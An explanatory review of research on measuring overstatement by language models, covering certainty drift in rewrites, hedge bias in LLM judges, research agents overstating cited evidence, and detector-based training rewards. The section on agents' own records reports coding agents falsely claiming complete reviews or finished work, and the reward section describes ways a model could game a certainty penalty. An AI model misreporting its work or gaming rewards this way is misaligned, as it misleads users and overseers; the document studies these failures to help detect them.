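Rewriting a text repeatedly can make the problem worse. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, nearly all of the change came in the first round, but certainty kept rising for radiology sentences. Claude Haiku had made 20% of these sentences more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share that became less certain stayed roughly the same.

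A model has more hedges to weaken in radiology reports, which contained 4.84 hedges and similar markers per 100 words, against 1.54 in the scientific findings. In one chain, an opacity that "could represent an early pneumonia" became infiltrates that "are suggested by" the image, and then infiltration that "is evidenced by" it. Each step is small enough to pass as a paraphrase, so a check that compares each version only with the previous one could miss the total change.

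Belem and colleagues also tested whole abstracts and radiology findings. The judge first had to match each claim in the source to its counterpart in the output, if it had one. Certainty shifted in 15% to 25% of claims from abstracts but only 2% to 5% of sentences from radiology reports. In the abstracts, certainty rose 3 to 11 times as often as it fell. No human raters have checked this version of the judge, and an error in matching two claims would look like a change in certainty.

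### What a better prompt can fix

Belem and colleagues had models rewrite scientific findings and added three instructions to the prompt one after another. Telling the models to preserve the meaning and not to hallucinate reduced distortion somewhat, but they still raised certainty more often than they lowered it. When the prompt also said "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text", they raised and lowered it about equally often. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news-style rewrites.

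About 40% of the rewrites were therefore still distorted, even though the average bias had nearly disappeared. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, but that makes little difference to someone reading a single summary. Some of the 40% will be false alarms or very small shifts, but the published results don't separate the "clearly" verdicts from the "slightly" ones.

### The conflict over temperature

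A model's *temperature* controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word, a method called greedy decoding. Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased distortion of scientific findings by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and that most of the extra shifts were rises. Peters and Chin-Yee found the opposite for generalised conclusions. The odds that a summary contained one were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend a low temperature for important summaries.

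The two studies measure different things. Peters and Chin-Yee coded scope, not certainty, and they note that the broader claims often still contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". They counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as a generalisation, but a judge of certainty could reasonably see no difference. They also asked for summaries of whole abstracts, while Belem and colleagues asked for rewrites of single sentences.

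Both results could therefore be correct. With greedy decoding, a model may tend to keep an abstract's past tense but replace its cautious verbs with more common, firmer ones. Nobody seems to have tested this by applying both measures to the same outputs. Until someone does, lowering the temperature is not a safe way to prevent overstatement in general.

### Why journalists score lower than the models

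Belem and colleagues also ran their judge on human-written news versions of the findings. It found a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' news-style rewrites. The same judge assessed both groups, but the journalists weren't rewriting a given sentence on request, and they may have copied wording from the paper or its press release.

Human labels on overlapping data suggest that certainty changes much more often. Wührl and colleagues also took their pairs from the SPICED dataset. In their labels, certainty rises in 33% of news pairs, more than the judge's total for rises and falls combined. Across news and tweets, certainty changes in 60% of pairs.

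Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose the pairs. Wührl and colleagues left out findings that were almost identical to their source, and Belem and colleagues don't mention doing so. But the measurement method probably matters more. Wührl and colleagues' labellers rated each finding separately, so labelling errors can make an unchanged finding look changed. The language model judge compares both texts and can answer that there is no clear difference, and its contradictory answers are counted as ties.

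The human labels therefore probably overcount changes, and the judge may miss some small ones. Having several people compare the same news pairs side by side would show which figure is more accurate.

### Breaking the judgement into questions

A judge that gives only an overall verdict can be hard to check. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (Sheth, Jonke and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model answer 30 questions about whether a summary is faithful to its source. Six of the questions fall under "Certainty Calibration", including whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests" and whether it presents a preliminary finding as established fact.

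Most of the questions are worded for a yes-or-no answer, but the model answers each with a score from 1 to 10. The method averages the scores under each of five headings, and a small neural network trained on human labels turns the five averages into a verdict of faithful or unfaithful. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, the method achieved 74.9% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful texts) on news summaries in eight languages. Asking the model directly for a verdict achieved 70.1%.

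The labels cover every kind of unfaithfulness, so the result doesn't show how well the method detects a lost hedge. The certainty average is also an imperfect measure of certainty, because one of its six questions is mainly about who made a claim, and the other four headings also contain certainty questions.

Averaging can also hide a shift in certainty. Four of the six certainty questions ask about a fault, such as dropping a hedge, and the other two ask whether the summary gets something right. If the model answers literally, a summary with every fault would score 10 on the four questions and 1 on the other two, for an average of 7. A perfect summary would score 1 on the four and 10 on the two, for an average of 4. The averages would differ by only three points, even though the scores on each question differ by nine. The model may instead treat a high score as good on every question, but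 a developer could remove the doubt by wording all six questions so that a high score means the same thing on each.

The individual answers may be more useful than the average for detecting overstatement. If the model answers that a summary dropped a hedge, an editor can look for that hedge in the source. The questions would also need to cover deflation, since most of them now check only whether the summary is too certain. Running them on Belem and colleagues' control sets could then show which answers change with a known shift in certainty.

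### When judges penalise hedges

People often use language models to judge which answer is correct or better, but hedges can wrongly influence their judgments. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers without changing their content. The judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the given answer was correct.

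When GPT-4o judged correct answers written by GPT-4, it accepted 92.7% of the plain versions but only 73.7% of the hedged ones. Llama 3 (8B)'s acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, accepted slightly more of GPT-4's hedged answers than of its plain ones. Hedging barely affected human judges, whose accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones, though they saw only 100 answers of each kind.

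Hedging could reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 (70B) as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5's in 58.6% of comparisons. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's answers lowered its win rate to 22.8%.

These judges are old, but researchers still test for the problem. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs wrong answers that begin with phrases like "It is definitively established that" with right answers that begin "It is possible that". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for a preference for assertive answers, among other biases. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI reviewers gave higher ratings after someone rewrote an abstract to overclaim.

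A judge of certainty only has to notice hedges, so this bias against them matters mainly when the question is broader. If a developer asks which of two summaries is better, the model might choose the one that leaves out a "may" that was in the source. It is safer to ask only which text sounds more certain and to assess quality with a separate prompt.

A judge asked only about a sentence's main finding can still give the wrong verdict if it reacts to hedges elsewhere in the sentence. "Walking prevents falls, possibly because it strengthens the legs" states the main finding firmly and hedges only the explanation. Belem and colleagues' prompt is about the main finding, but their control edits changed only the wording that affects that finding, so they don't show whether hedges elsewhere change the judge's verdict. A developer could test this by adding hedges to side remarks and checking that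 the verdict stays at "no clear difference".

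## Checking a conclusion against many documents or an agent's own record

Suppose that, of five studies of walking and falls, three found fewer falls among regular walkers and two found no difference. A report concludes that regular walkers fall less and cites only the three. Each citation supports the conclusion, but the evidence as a whole is mixed. A detector that compares the conclusion with a single source sentence will miss this problem, however well it measures certainty or causal strength.

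Giving the checker all five studies doesn't help if it only looks for support. The entailment checkers described earlier keep only the best match for each claim, so a claim passes if one study supports it, no matter how many others contradict it.

The problem matters most for research agents, AI systems that search the web and write a report with citations. Their citations often fail simpler tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated 14 language models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the facts attributed to them. Deeper searching made this worse. Even if every citation were correct, a report could still contain the conclusion about walking.

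### Counting the documents on each side

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, keep the documents separate. A language model splits a response into claims and then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores summarise the labels, and lower is better for both:

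CS-C = (claims in conflict) ÷ (all claims)

CS-R = the average, over all claims, of (contradicting documents) ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

The claim that regular walkers fall less has a ratio of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. CS-C alone can miss the worst claims, because a claim that all five studies contradicted would not be in conflict and would add nothing to CS-C, although its ratio would be 1.

The method counts a document as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. This rewards balanced claims such as "Some studies found fewer falls and others found no difference", which all five studies partly support. But it also accepts claims that are too broad. If every study covered only women over 65, each would still partly support a claim about older people in general. Singha Roy and colleagues similarly object that a claim can be supported by every document it cites and still leave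 out what those documents say against it.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method detected conflicts with an F1 of 0.94 on 2,293 examples. About half of the examples come from datasets that plant false answers in the documents, such as a wrong founding year for a university. These contradictions are probably easier to spot than a scientific disagreement. On 434 examples about contentious questions, where the disagreements are real, the F1 was 0.95, but 355 of them contain a conflict, so always answering "conflict" would give an F1 of 0.90.

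Liu, Halfaker and colleagues also gave three models conflicting passages on 100 contentious questions and had them write short reports. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict. Asking the models to hedge and to acknowledge disagreement lowered CS-C by at most 0.02, and a longer list of rules raised Qwen3's score from 0.539 to 0.558.

The models may have followed the longer rules more closely than this result suggests. If a report says that one study found fewer falls and another found no difference, the splitter may turn the sentence into two claims, each of which the other study contradicts. A balanced report can then score as badly as a one-sided one. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the longer rules didn't appear to help.

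Counting also gives every document the same weight. In another experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, received a list of the conflicts in their evidence, and answered again. Accuracy rose for all four models, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. But one model first answered correctly that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then switched to the wrong answer after the conflict check pointed to several authoritative-looking pages that said chewing it was illegal too.

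### Weighing the evidence by topic

SmoothScore, the pipeline that Singha Roy and colleagues built to measure smoothing, replaces the count with a judgement about what the evidence supports. It has five steps:

1. GPT-5-mini picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight. It copies each in the report's own words, with its hedges, conditions and stated scope.
2. Two prompts run on every pair of conclusion and cited document. The "support agent" extracts quotations that back the conclusion, and the "skeptic agent" extracts quotations that contradict or limit it.
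3. The model proposes *aspects*, the topics on which each document bears on the conclusion, such as cost or performance. It then merges duplicates across documents.
4. It files each quotation under the aspect it discusses, whichever side it favours.
5. GPT-5 reads the conclusion with the sorted quotations and scores it from 1 to 5.

Sorting by aspect groups comparable findings. In the earlier example about image generators, the human ratings that favoured Emu3 and the automatic benchmark that favoured SDXL both concern performance, so the judge receives them together.

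The score depends on the smallest change that would make the conclusion faithful to the evidence.

| Score | Smallest repair |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat, leaving the conclusion otherwise unchanged |
| 3 | Change something important, such as its scope or confidence |
| 4 | Substantially narrow or rebalance the whole conclusion |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues treat a score of 3 or more as material overstatement and 4 or more as severe.

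One of their examples shows why they tell the judge not to count quotations. A report predicted that reinforcement learning, especially with rewards a program can verify, would become "a mainstream component" of training models to reason. The pipeline found 61 quotations supporting this claim and 77 against it, but the judge gave it a 2. Many of the objections concerned tasks where no program can verify the answer, or rival methods that also work. A method can be mainstream without working everywhere or beating every rival, so the claim needed only a caveat.

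The judge's instructions contain two scoring rules that can conflict. The first is to score by the smallest repair. The second, which appears later, is to score by the balance of evidence, with the repair labels described as "not the test". If the opposing evidence is as direct and broad as the support, a claim gets a 3 under the second rule, but it arguably needs rebalancing, which is a 4. The share of conclusions scoring 3 or more is therefore probably more dependable than the share scoring 4 or more.

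The pipeline also requires many model calls. An average report from Gemini Deep Research had about seven conclusions and 39 documents, or roughly 270 conclusion-document pairs. Each pair needs one call for support, one for objections and one for aspects, which makes about 800 calls before any merging or scoring.

### How often research agents overstate their evidence

Singha Roy and colleagues scored seven systems on four sets of research questions. The table gives the results for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. The last column is the share of cited pages that the system opened while writing.

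| System | Mean score | Scored 3 or more | Scored 4 or more | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | Under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | Unknown |

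(The figures for opened pages are not fully comparable. The Claude models may also have seen page text in encrypted search results, which the researchers couldn't read. QUEST, an open research agent, opened most of its pages but saw only extracts that another model had chosen to suit its stated goal.)

Some of the overstated conclusions combine findings that nobody has tested together. One report claimed that combining three techniques for making a model more efficient would keep it fast at very large sizes. The documents showed that each technique can help in particular settings, but none combined all three. Checking the three findings separately would not have revealed the problem.

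Citing more documents gives the skeptic agent more text in which to find objections, but this probably doesn't inflate the scores directly. Systems that cite more do tend to get higher (worse) scores, and Gemini, whose scores are high, cited by far the most documents. Within a single system, though, reports that cite more documents score about the same as the others (a rank correlation of 0.03).

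### The 73-claim human check

Two of the researchers scored 73 conclusions with the judge's rubric, without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time. The judge matched one of them, Annotator 1, 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time.

Agreement on the flags matters more for a detector. Annotator 1 gave a score of 3 or more to 62% of the conclusions that the judge flagged with a score of 3 or more. Someone who acted on every flag would therefore act on many that a careful reader would reject. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since the two researchers also disagreed about which conclusions reached a 3 (a kappa of 0.62).

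The mean scores show a further problem.

| Scored by | GPT-5.6 Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research | Gap between Luna and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 | 1.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 | 1.54 |

All three model judges put the systems in the same order as the annotator, so the order doesn't seem to come from GPT-5 favouring another OpenAI model. But the judges' scores put Luna and Gemini further apart, by 1.33 to 1.54 points compared with 0.75 for the annotator. The scores themselves also depend heavily on the judge. Luna is rated fairly careful by GPT-5 but materially overconfident by Claude Sonnet 4.5. SmoothScore is therefore better suited to ranking systems than to estimating what share of their conclusions are too strong.

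This check covered the final scores but not how the evidence was gathered. To test the evidence-gathering, Singha Roy and colleagues had Luna and Sonnet 5 revise their reports and graded the revisions against experts' rubrics for each question. Luna's grade rose by 4.4 points and Sonnet's by 12.0 when they were given the evidence SmoothScore had extracted. The gains were 4.1 and 9.7 with the full documents, which were five to ten times as long, and 0.4 and 1.1 with no extra material. The extracted evidence was evidently useful, although the rubrics measure a report's overall quality, not whether its conclusions are too strong.

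### Giving the writer the documents

An agent that has read only a search snippet may miss the limitations further down the page. Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether this causes overstatement by having Luna and Sonnet 5 rewrite their reports on 61 questions. In some versions, the model received the full text of every document it had cited. In some, it also received instructions to state the conditions behind each result, report disagreements, avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion, and use conclusive language only when it was clearly warranted. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

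| What the model received | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

For both models, the documents and instructions together removed more overstatement than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense, because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't seen and may still leave out one it has. Luna originally concluded, for example, that a system that keeps learning should never permanently freeze the parameters that store old knowledge, although some of its own sources reported that freezing works. With the documents and instructions, it listed freezing as one of several options.

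Some of the measured improvement may come from tailoring the reports to the rubric, because the instructions list almost exactly the faults that the rubric penalises. Having people compare the old and new reports would show how much of the improvement readers notice.

The result also seems to conflict with ConflictScore's, where instructions to hedge made little difference even though models were given the conflicting passages. Differences in the models and questions may explain this, or differences in the unit of scoring. SmoothScore copies each conclusion together with its qualifications, while ConflictScore may separate them. A developer could test which explanation is right by running both scores on the same reports.

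### Documents that the agent never cited

SmoothScore treats the cited documents as all the evidence. If an agent finds only the three favourable studies of walking, its conclusion will match its sources perfectly and score 1.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) treats what an agent reads as a biased sample and uses the agent's search log to correct the bias. Suppose a search returns five studies that support a claim and five that oppose it. If the agent has an 80% chance of opening each supporting study and a 20% chance of opening each opposing one, it will read four supporting studies and one opposing study on average. Weighting each study it reads by 1 ÷ (its chance of being opened) gives 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 supporting studies and 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 opposing ones, the same balance as in the search results.

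The published method also has a model predict the direction of the evidence in the unread documents. On questions from medical reviews, its estimate of the overall direction of the evidence had 9.2% less error than a simple average of the documents the agent read. On runs of a public research agent, it had 60.1% less error. The method needs a record of the selection probabilities, and it cannot correct for documents that the search never returned.

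Evaluators can also compare the agent's conclusion with an existing expert synthesis. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) uses Cochrane reviews, which pool the studies on a medical question by a set procedure. For three deep-research systems, between 55% and 75% of the conclusions included at least one fact that contradicted the matching review. This test can catch an agent that missed half the literature, but it works only where a good review exists. An agent that has found a newer trial may also have good reason to disagree.

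### Scoring a paper against its own body

A system that checks a single paper against itself doesn't need to choose source documents. RIGOURATE, which James and colleagues built to score overstatement in machine-learning papers, treats the abstract and introduction as the output and the rest of the paper as the source. It therefore checks whether researchers have oversold their own results.

Its 10,641 claims come from 872 papers submitted to two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS. It includes only papers whose reviewers all gave the same overall score, to reduce the effect of individual reviewers' opinions. Eight language models voted on which sentences were claims and which passages, tables and figures were relevant to each. The same models then scored the claims from 0 to 1, with and without the peer reviews.

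To show what the scores respond to, James and colleagues rewrote a claim from a paper on how language models represent sentences and kept the evidence fixed. A version with the words "we formally prove" scored 0.85, because the evidence was experimental. A version that began "our observations suggest" and described the effect as one of several scored 0.1. These are the scores we would want, but a model that penalized bold wording without using the evidence could produce the same ones. Rescoring the claims with the evidence hidden would show how much the model relies on the evidence.

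James and colleagues measure agreement with the *concordance correlation coefficient* (CCC). Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one set of scores is systematically higher than the other:

CCC = 2 r s₁ s₂ ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets, and m₁ and m₂ are their means. If a model scored every claim exactly 0.2 too high, and both sets had a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation would be 1 but the CCC would be 0.67.

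Fine-tuning raised the CCC of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, from 0.32 to 0.58. The best larger models without fine-tuning, GPT-5-mini and Ovis2-34B, both reached 0.49. Most of Qwen's gain came from training on text alone, which brought it to 0.53, and the rest came from adding the figures and tables.

### When models mark their own labels

The CCC of 0.58 measures agreement with other language models. The reference score for each test claim is the average of the scores from the eight models, and the training scores came from the same eight. If these models wrongly treat all confident wording as overstatement, the fine-tuned model will learn this error, and repeating it will raise its test score.

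One panel member, Qwen3-VL-30B, is a larger relative of the Qwen model that scored highest after fine-tuning, so the similarity between them might explain some of the fine-tuned model's high score. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because two models from other developers also improved a lot (from 0.11 to 0.48 and from 0.09 to 0.32). James and colleagues also removed each panel member in turn, and the average scores hardly changed. No single model therefore dominated the results, but all eight could still share a mistake.

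Peer reviews could in principle avoid this circularity, since people wrote them. But adding a review raised the average score by only 0.028. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, which James and colleagues interpret as better calibration. Noise would produce the same pattern, because a model that happened to score a claim unusually low the first time will probably score it higher the second time, whatever text is added in between. Rescoring the claims with a review of a different paper would separate the two explanations.

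The main evidence from outside the panel is therefore the small human check mentioned earlier, which had an alpha of 0.62. It suggests that the panel is roughly accurate, but 30 claims per evaluator are too few to show whether the panel misjudges a particular type of claim, such as theoretical results. The easiest way to make the CCC more meaningful would be to have people label a few hundred test claims and keep the existing training labels.

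### Finding the step that introduced the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. A hedge can disappear at any of these steps. Comparing the report with the web page will show that the hedge was lost, but not at which step.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compare each agent's output with what that agent received. If the searcher writes that walking "may prevent" falls and the researcher changes this to "prevents", the researcher made the error. An orchestrator that then copies "prevents" is faithful to the notes it received.

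For each sentence, a language model first looks for passages in the agent's input that fully support it. If there are none, the sentence is a *hallucination*. If there are, the method checks the citations and can find three further errors:

- **Uncited input reliance:** the agent relied on material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent's input had citations, but its own sentence has none.
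- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence has some of the citations it needs, but not all.

If the sentence passes, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passages and repeats the test, until it finds an error or reaches a web page. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences (kappa = 0.62).

The results suggest that errors are much more common when agents combine documents. In Nvidia's AI-Q and in MS-Agent, the components that handled one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 6% of the outputs sampled. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 62% when it summarised all the pages from a query together.

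In AI-Q's final reports, only 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors that reached those reports, mostly citation errors rather than hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues tried telling the orchestrator not to use uncited material and, separately, replacing the researchers' notes with extracts from the original pages. On a larger set of questions, each change raised the share of supported sentences by about five points from a baseline of 64.5%. The standard errors are three to four points, so these gains are uncertain.

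The hallucination label is too coarse for measuring overstatement. It covers both partly supported and unsupported sentences, so a sentence that drops a "may" from its source gets the same label as one with an invented statistic. A developer could keep the tracing but replace the support test at each step with a judge that compares the claim's certainty with its source's.

### An agent's actions as the source

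When an agent reports on its own work, the source can be a log instead of a document. Coding agents read files, run commands and then tell the user what they did, while the software records every action. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) use these records in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* to check whether agents did the reviewing they reported.

The OverclaimBench test suite has five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service, vetting 240 mathematical proofs and planning work from 519 documents. Each set of files fits within the tested models' context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once. The prompts ask the agent to describe how it scoped its review and don't pressure it to lie.

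A program measures coverage without using a language model. It finds the lines unique to each file, then searches for those lines in the results of the agent's commands. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears there, but not if the agent only listed the file's name.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, is used only when the agent left some files untouched. It reads the agent's final message, any saved report and the list of files the agent did and didn't touch, then decides whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two outcomes misleading.

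Across 1,140 runs of 12 models, agents failed to touch every file in 67.9% of runs. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading. The table shows some of the models, and its last three columns give shares of the incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed complete | Left out the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
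| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 (27B) | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 53% | 28% | 20% |

In the most extreme published example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. A report can also mislead by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them, an omission that a check for false statements would miss.

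These rates come from demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the files to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus on them.

### Why a log is easier to check than prose

To decide whether "walking prevents falls" overstates five studies, a judge has to interpret the claim, weigh the studies and decide which limitations matter, and two careful people may disagree at every stage. By contrast, an agent's claim that "I read all 240 files" is false if its log shows no content from one of them. A program that checks the log will reach the same answer every time, and anyone who doubts the answer can look up the missing file.

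A model still has to interpret what the agent claimed. Smyth and colleagues repeated that judgement eight times for each of the 774 incomplete reviews and got the same verdict all eight times for 91% of them. For most of the rest, the verdicts were split between an explicit claim and an omission, both of which count as misleading. The repeats show that the model's judgements are consistent, but not that people would agree with them.

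The coverage test is also lenient, because it counts a file as touched once the agent has read a single line. An agent can therefore claim to have read everything and pass after reading only half the text. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files to see whether unread material mattered. Agents that touched every file missed 32% of the defects, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and agents that admitted a gap missed 77%. The misses therefore come from incomplete reading and not from the false claim itself, but the false claim still matters because it gives the user no reason to look again.

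In an experiment with six models, requiring agents to delegate some of the reading to subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, but the misleading share of those reviews rose from 81% to 94%. The number of misleading reviews still fell from about 276 to 183. The share may have risen because the reviews that remained incomplete were the ones most prone to misleading reports anyway, rather than because delegation made any agent less honest.

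### What a log cannot settle

A log shows what text reached the model, but not whether the model examined it. Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off on a single flawed proof. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The coverage test would find nothing wrong, because the file had reached the model.

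Checking claims about results requires more than a list of files. *AgentSWE* (2026) compares agents' final reports with their actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they received. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An automated check could detect this mismatch by comparing the delivered file with the versions in the log.

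*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) uses a more general method that works on ordinary coding sessions. It translates the agent's plan, report and log into the same six types of action and compares them. This method doesn't require a separate test for each task, but the categories are so broad that a report of running the full test suite would presumably match a log in which the agent ran only one test.

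The hardest reports to check are those in which every logged step is accurate. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims it catalogues (69%) as overstating what the agent's work achieved. In one session, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the user's pull request tracked a different branch, in another copy of the project, so the changes never reached it. The log shows that the agent did everything it listed, so a checker would also need the user's request to see that the task was unfinished.

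## Using a detector as a training reward

A detector that measures overstatement could also help train a model to avoid it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same source, a program gives each one a score, called the *reward*, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. A detector has to meet a higher standard for training than for measurement, because training can lead the model to produce any kind of output that scores well, including kinds that score well by mistake.

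No published study appears to have trained a model directly on a source-relative certainty score such as δ. Belem and colleagues, who defined δ, tried to reduce distortion only by changing prompts and the way models choose words. The available evidence comes from training on related scores, such as those that measure whether a source entails a summary.

### Three ways to earn the reward

A simple reward subtracts a penalty for inflation from a score for general quality:

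R = quality − λ · max(0, δ)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty, and max(0, δ) is zero unless the output sounds more certain than its source. The table gives invented scores, with λ = 1, for five rewrites of the source "Regular walkers appear to have fewer falls". The symmetric version replaces max(0, δ) with |δ|, so it also penalises deflation. The last column adds a simple coverage term of 0.2 for any output that states the finding.

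| Rewrite | Quality | δ | R | Symmetric | Symmetric with coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: "People who walk regularly seem to fall less often." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inflated: "People who walk regularly fall less often." | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Over-hedged: "People who walk regularly might possibly fall less often." | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Copied: "Regular walkers appear to have fewer falls." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
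| Dropped: "The review looked at walking and falls." | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The simple reward penalizes the inflated rewrite, which would have scored highest on quality alone. But a model can get as high a reward by hedging everything, copying the source or dropping the claim as by rewriting the claim faithfully.

Errors in the detector would probably break these ties in favour of the wrong outputs. Suppose its estimate of δ is 0.1 too high half the time and 0.1 too low the other half. The faithful rewrite then loses 0.05 on average, because the high estimates reduce its reward by 0.1 and the low ones don't change it. The over-hedged rewrite loses nothing, because its δ stays well below zero, so the reward favours adding hedges as a safety margin.

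A symmetric penalty removes that advantage but makes copying more attractive. The same errors now lower the faithful rewrite's score by 0.1 on average, while a copy receives no penalty, because a detector that scores each text alone gives identical texts the same score. The coverage term doesn't discourage copying, since a copy covers everything. A developer would need a further penalty for long runs of shared words, or a task that rules out copying, such as rewriting for children. A length limit prevents a summariser from copying the whole document, but the summariser can still copy one sentence and leave out the caveat that follows.

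Coverage terms also encourage long outputs. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise the history that an AI agent keeps in memory. Its reward depends on how accurately and completely masked parts of that history can be reconstructed from the summary. Keeping nearly everything would maximise this score, so the reward also subtracts a penalty proportional to the summary's length.

Some problems remain after all these fixes. If the detector scores a whole document at once, a model can offset an inflated claim by over-hedging another, so the reward should score each claim separately. A certainty penalty also misses "Regular walking appears to prevent falls", which keeps the source's hedge but adds a causal claim. And if the detector is a saturated classifier, strengthening an already firm claim barely increases the penalty.

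### Penalising excess hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses over-hedging in image captioning, where the image serves as the source. A judge model compares the trained model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences and checks each one against the image. The reward decreases as the errors in the trained model's caption become more numerous or more severe.

A caption could avoid errors by calling a red awning "possibly red" or "red or orange". The judge's instructions therefore count such wording as an error when the image is clear. As a further safeguard, a program counts hedges and adjusts the reward:

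R ← R · exp(−0.1 · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

Here n_amb is the number of hedges and either-or phrases in the caption, and n_free is the number allowed without penalty, one for every 90 words. A 200-word caption with five hedges is allowed two, so it is penalized for the other three and keeps exp(−0.3), or 74%, of its reward.

The trained model used 0.89 hedges per 100 words with this adjustment and 1.75 without it. Accuracy and coverage barely changed, with false claims falling from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption and missing facts rising from 0.76 to 0.80. But the evaluation counted hedges with the same list of phrases as the penalty, so the model may have partly switched to hedges that aren't on the list.

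*ClaimDiff-RL* also guards against dropped claims. If the judge finds no differences between the two captions, the reward is neutral rather than the maximum, because a short caption that makes very few claims could otherwise earn the highest reward.

The hedging penalty would do harm if a developer applied it unchanged to rewriting, because it ignores how many hedges the source contains. If hedges were as frequent as in Belem and colleagues' radiology sentences, a faithful 200-word paraphrase would contain about ten. If all ten matched the list, eight would exceed the allowance, and the paraphrase would lose 55% of its reward. Setting the allowance, n_free, to the number of hedges in the source would fix the most obvious part of this problem, although counting hedges is a crude measure of certainty.

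### What happened when summarisers learned from entailment

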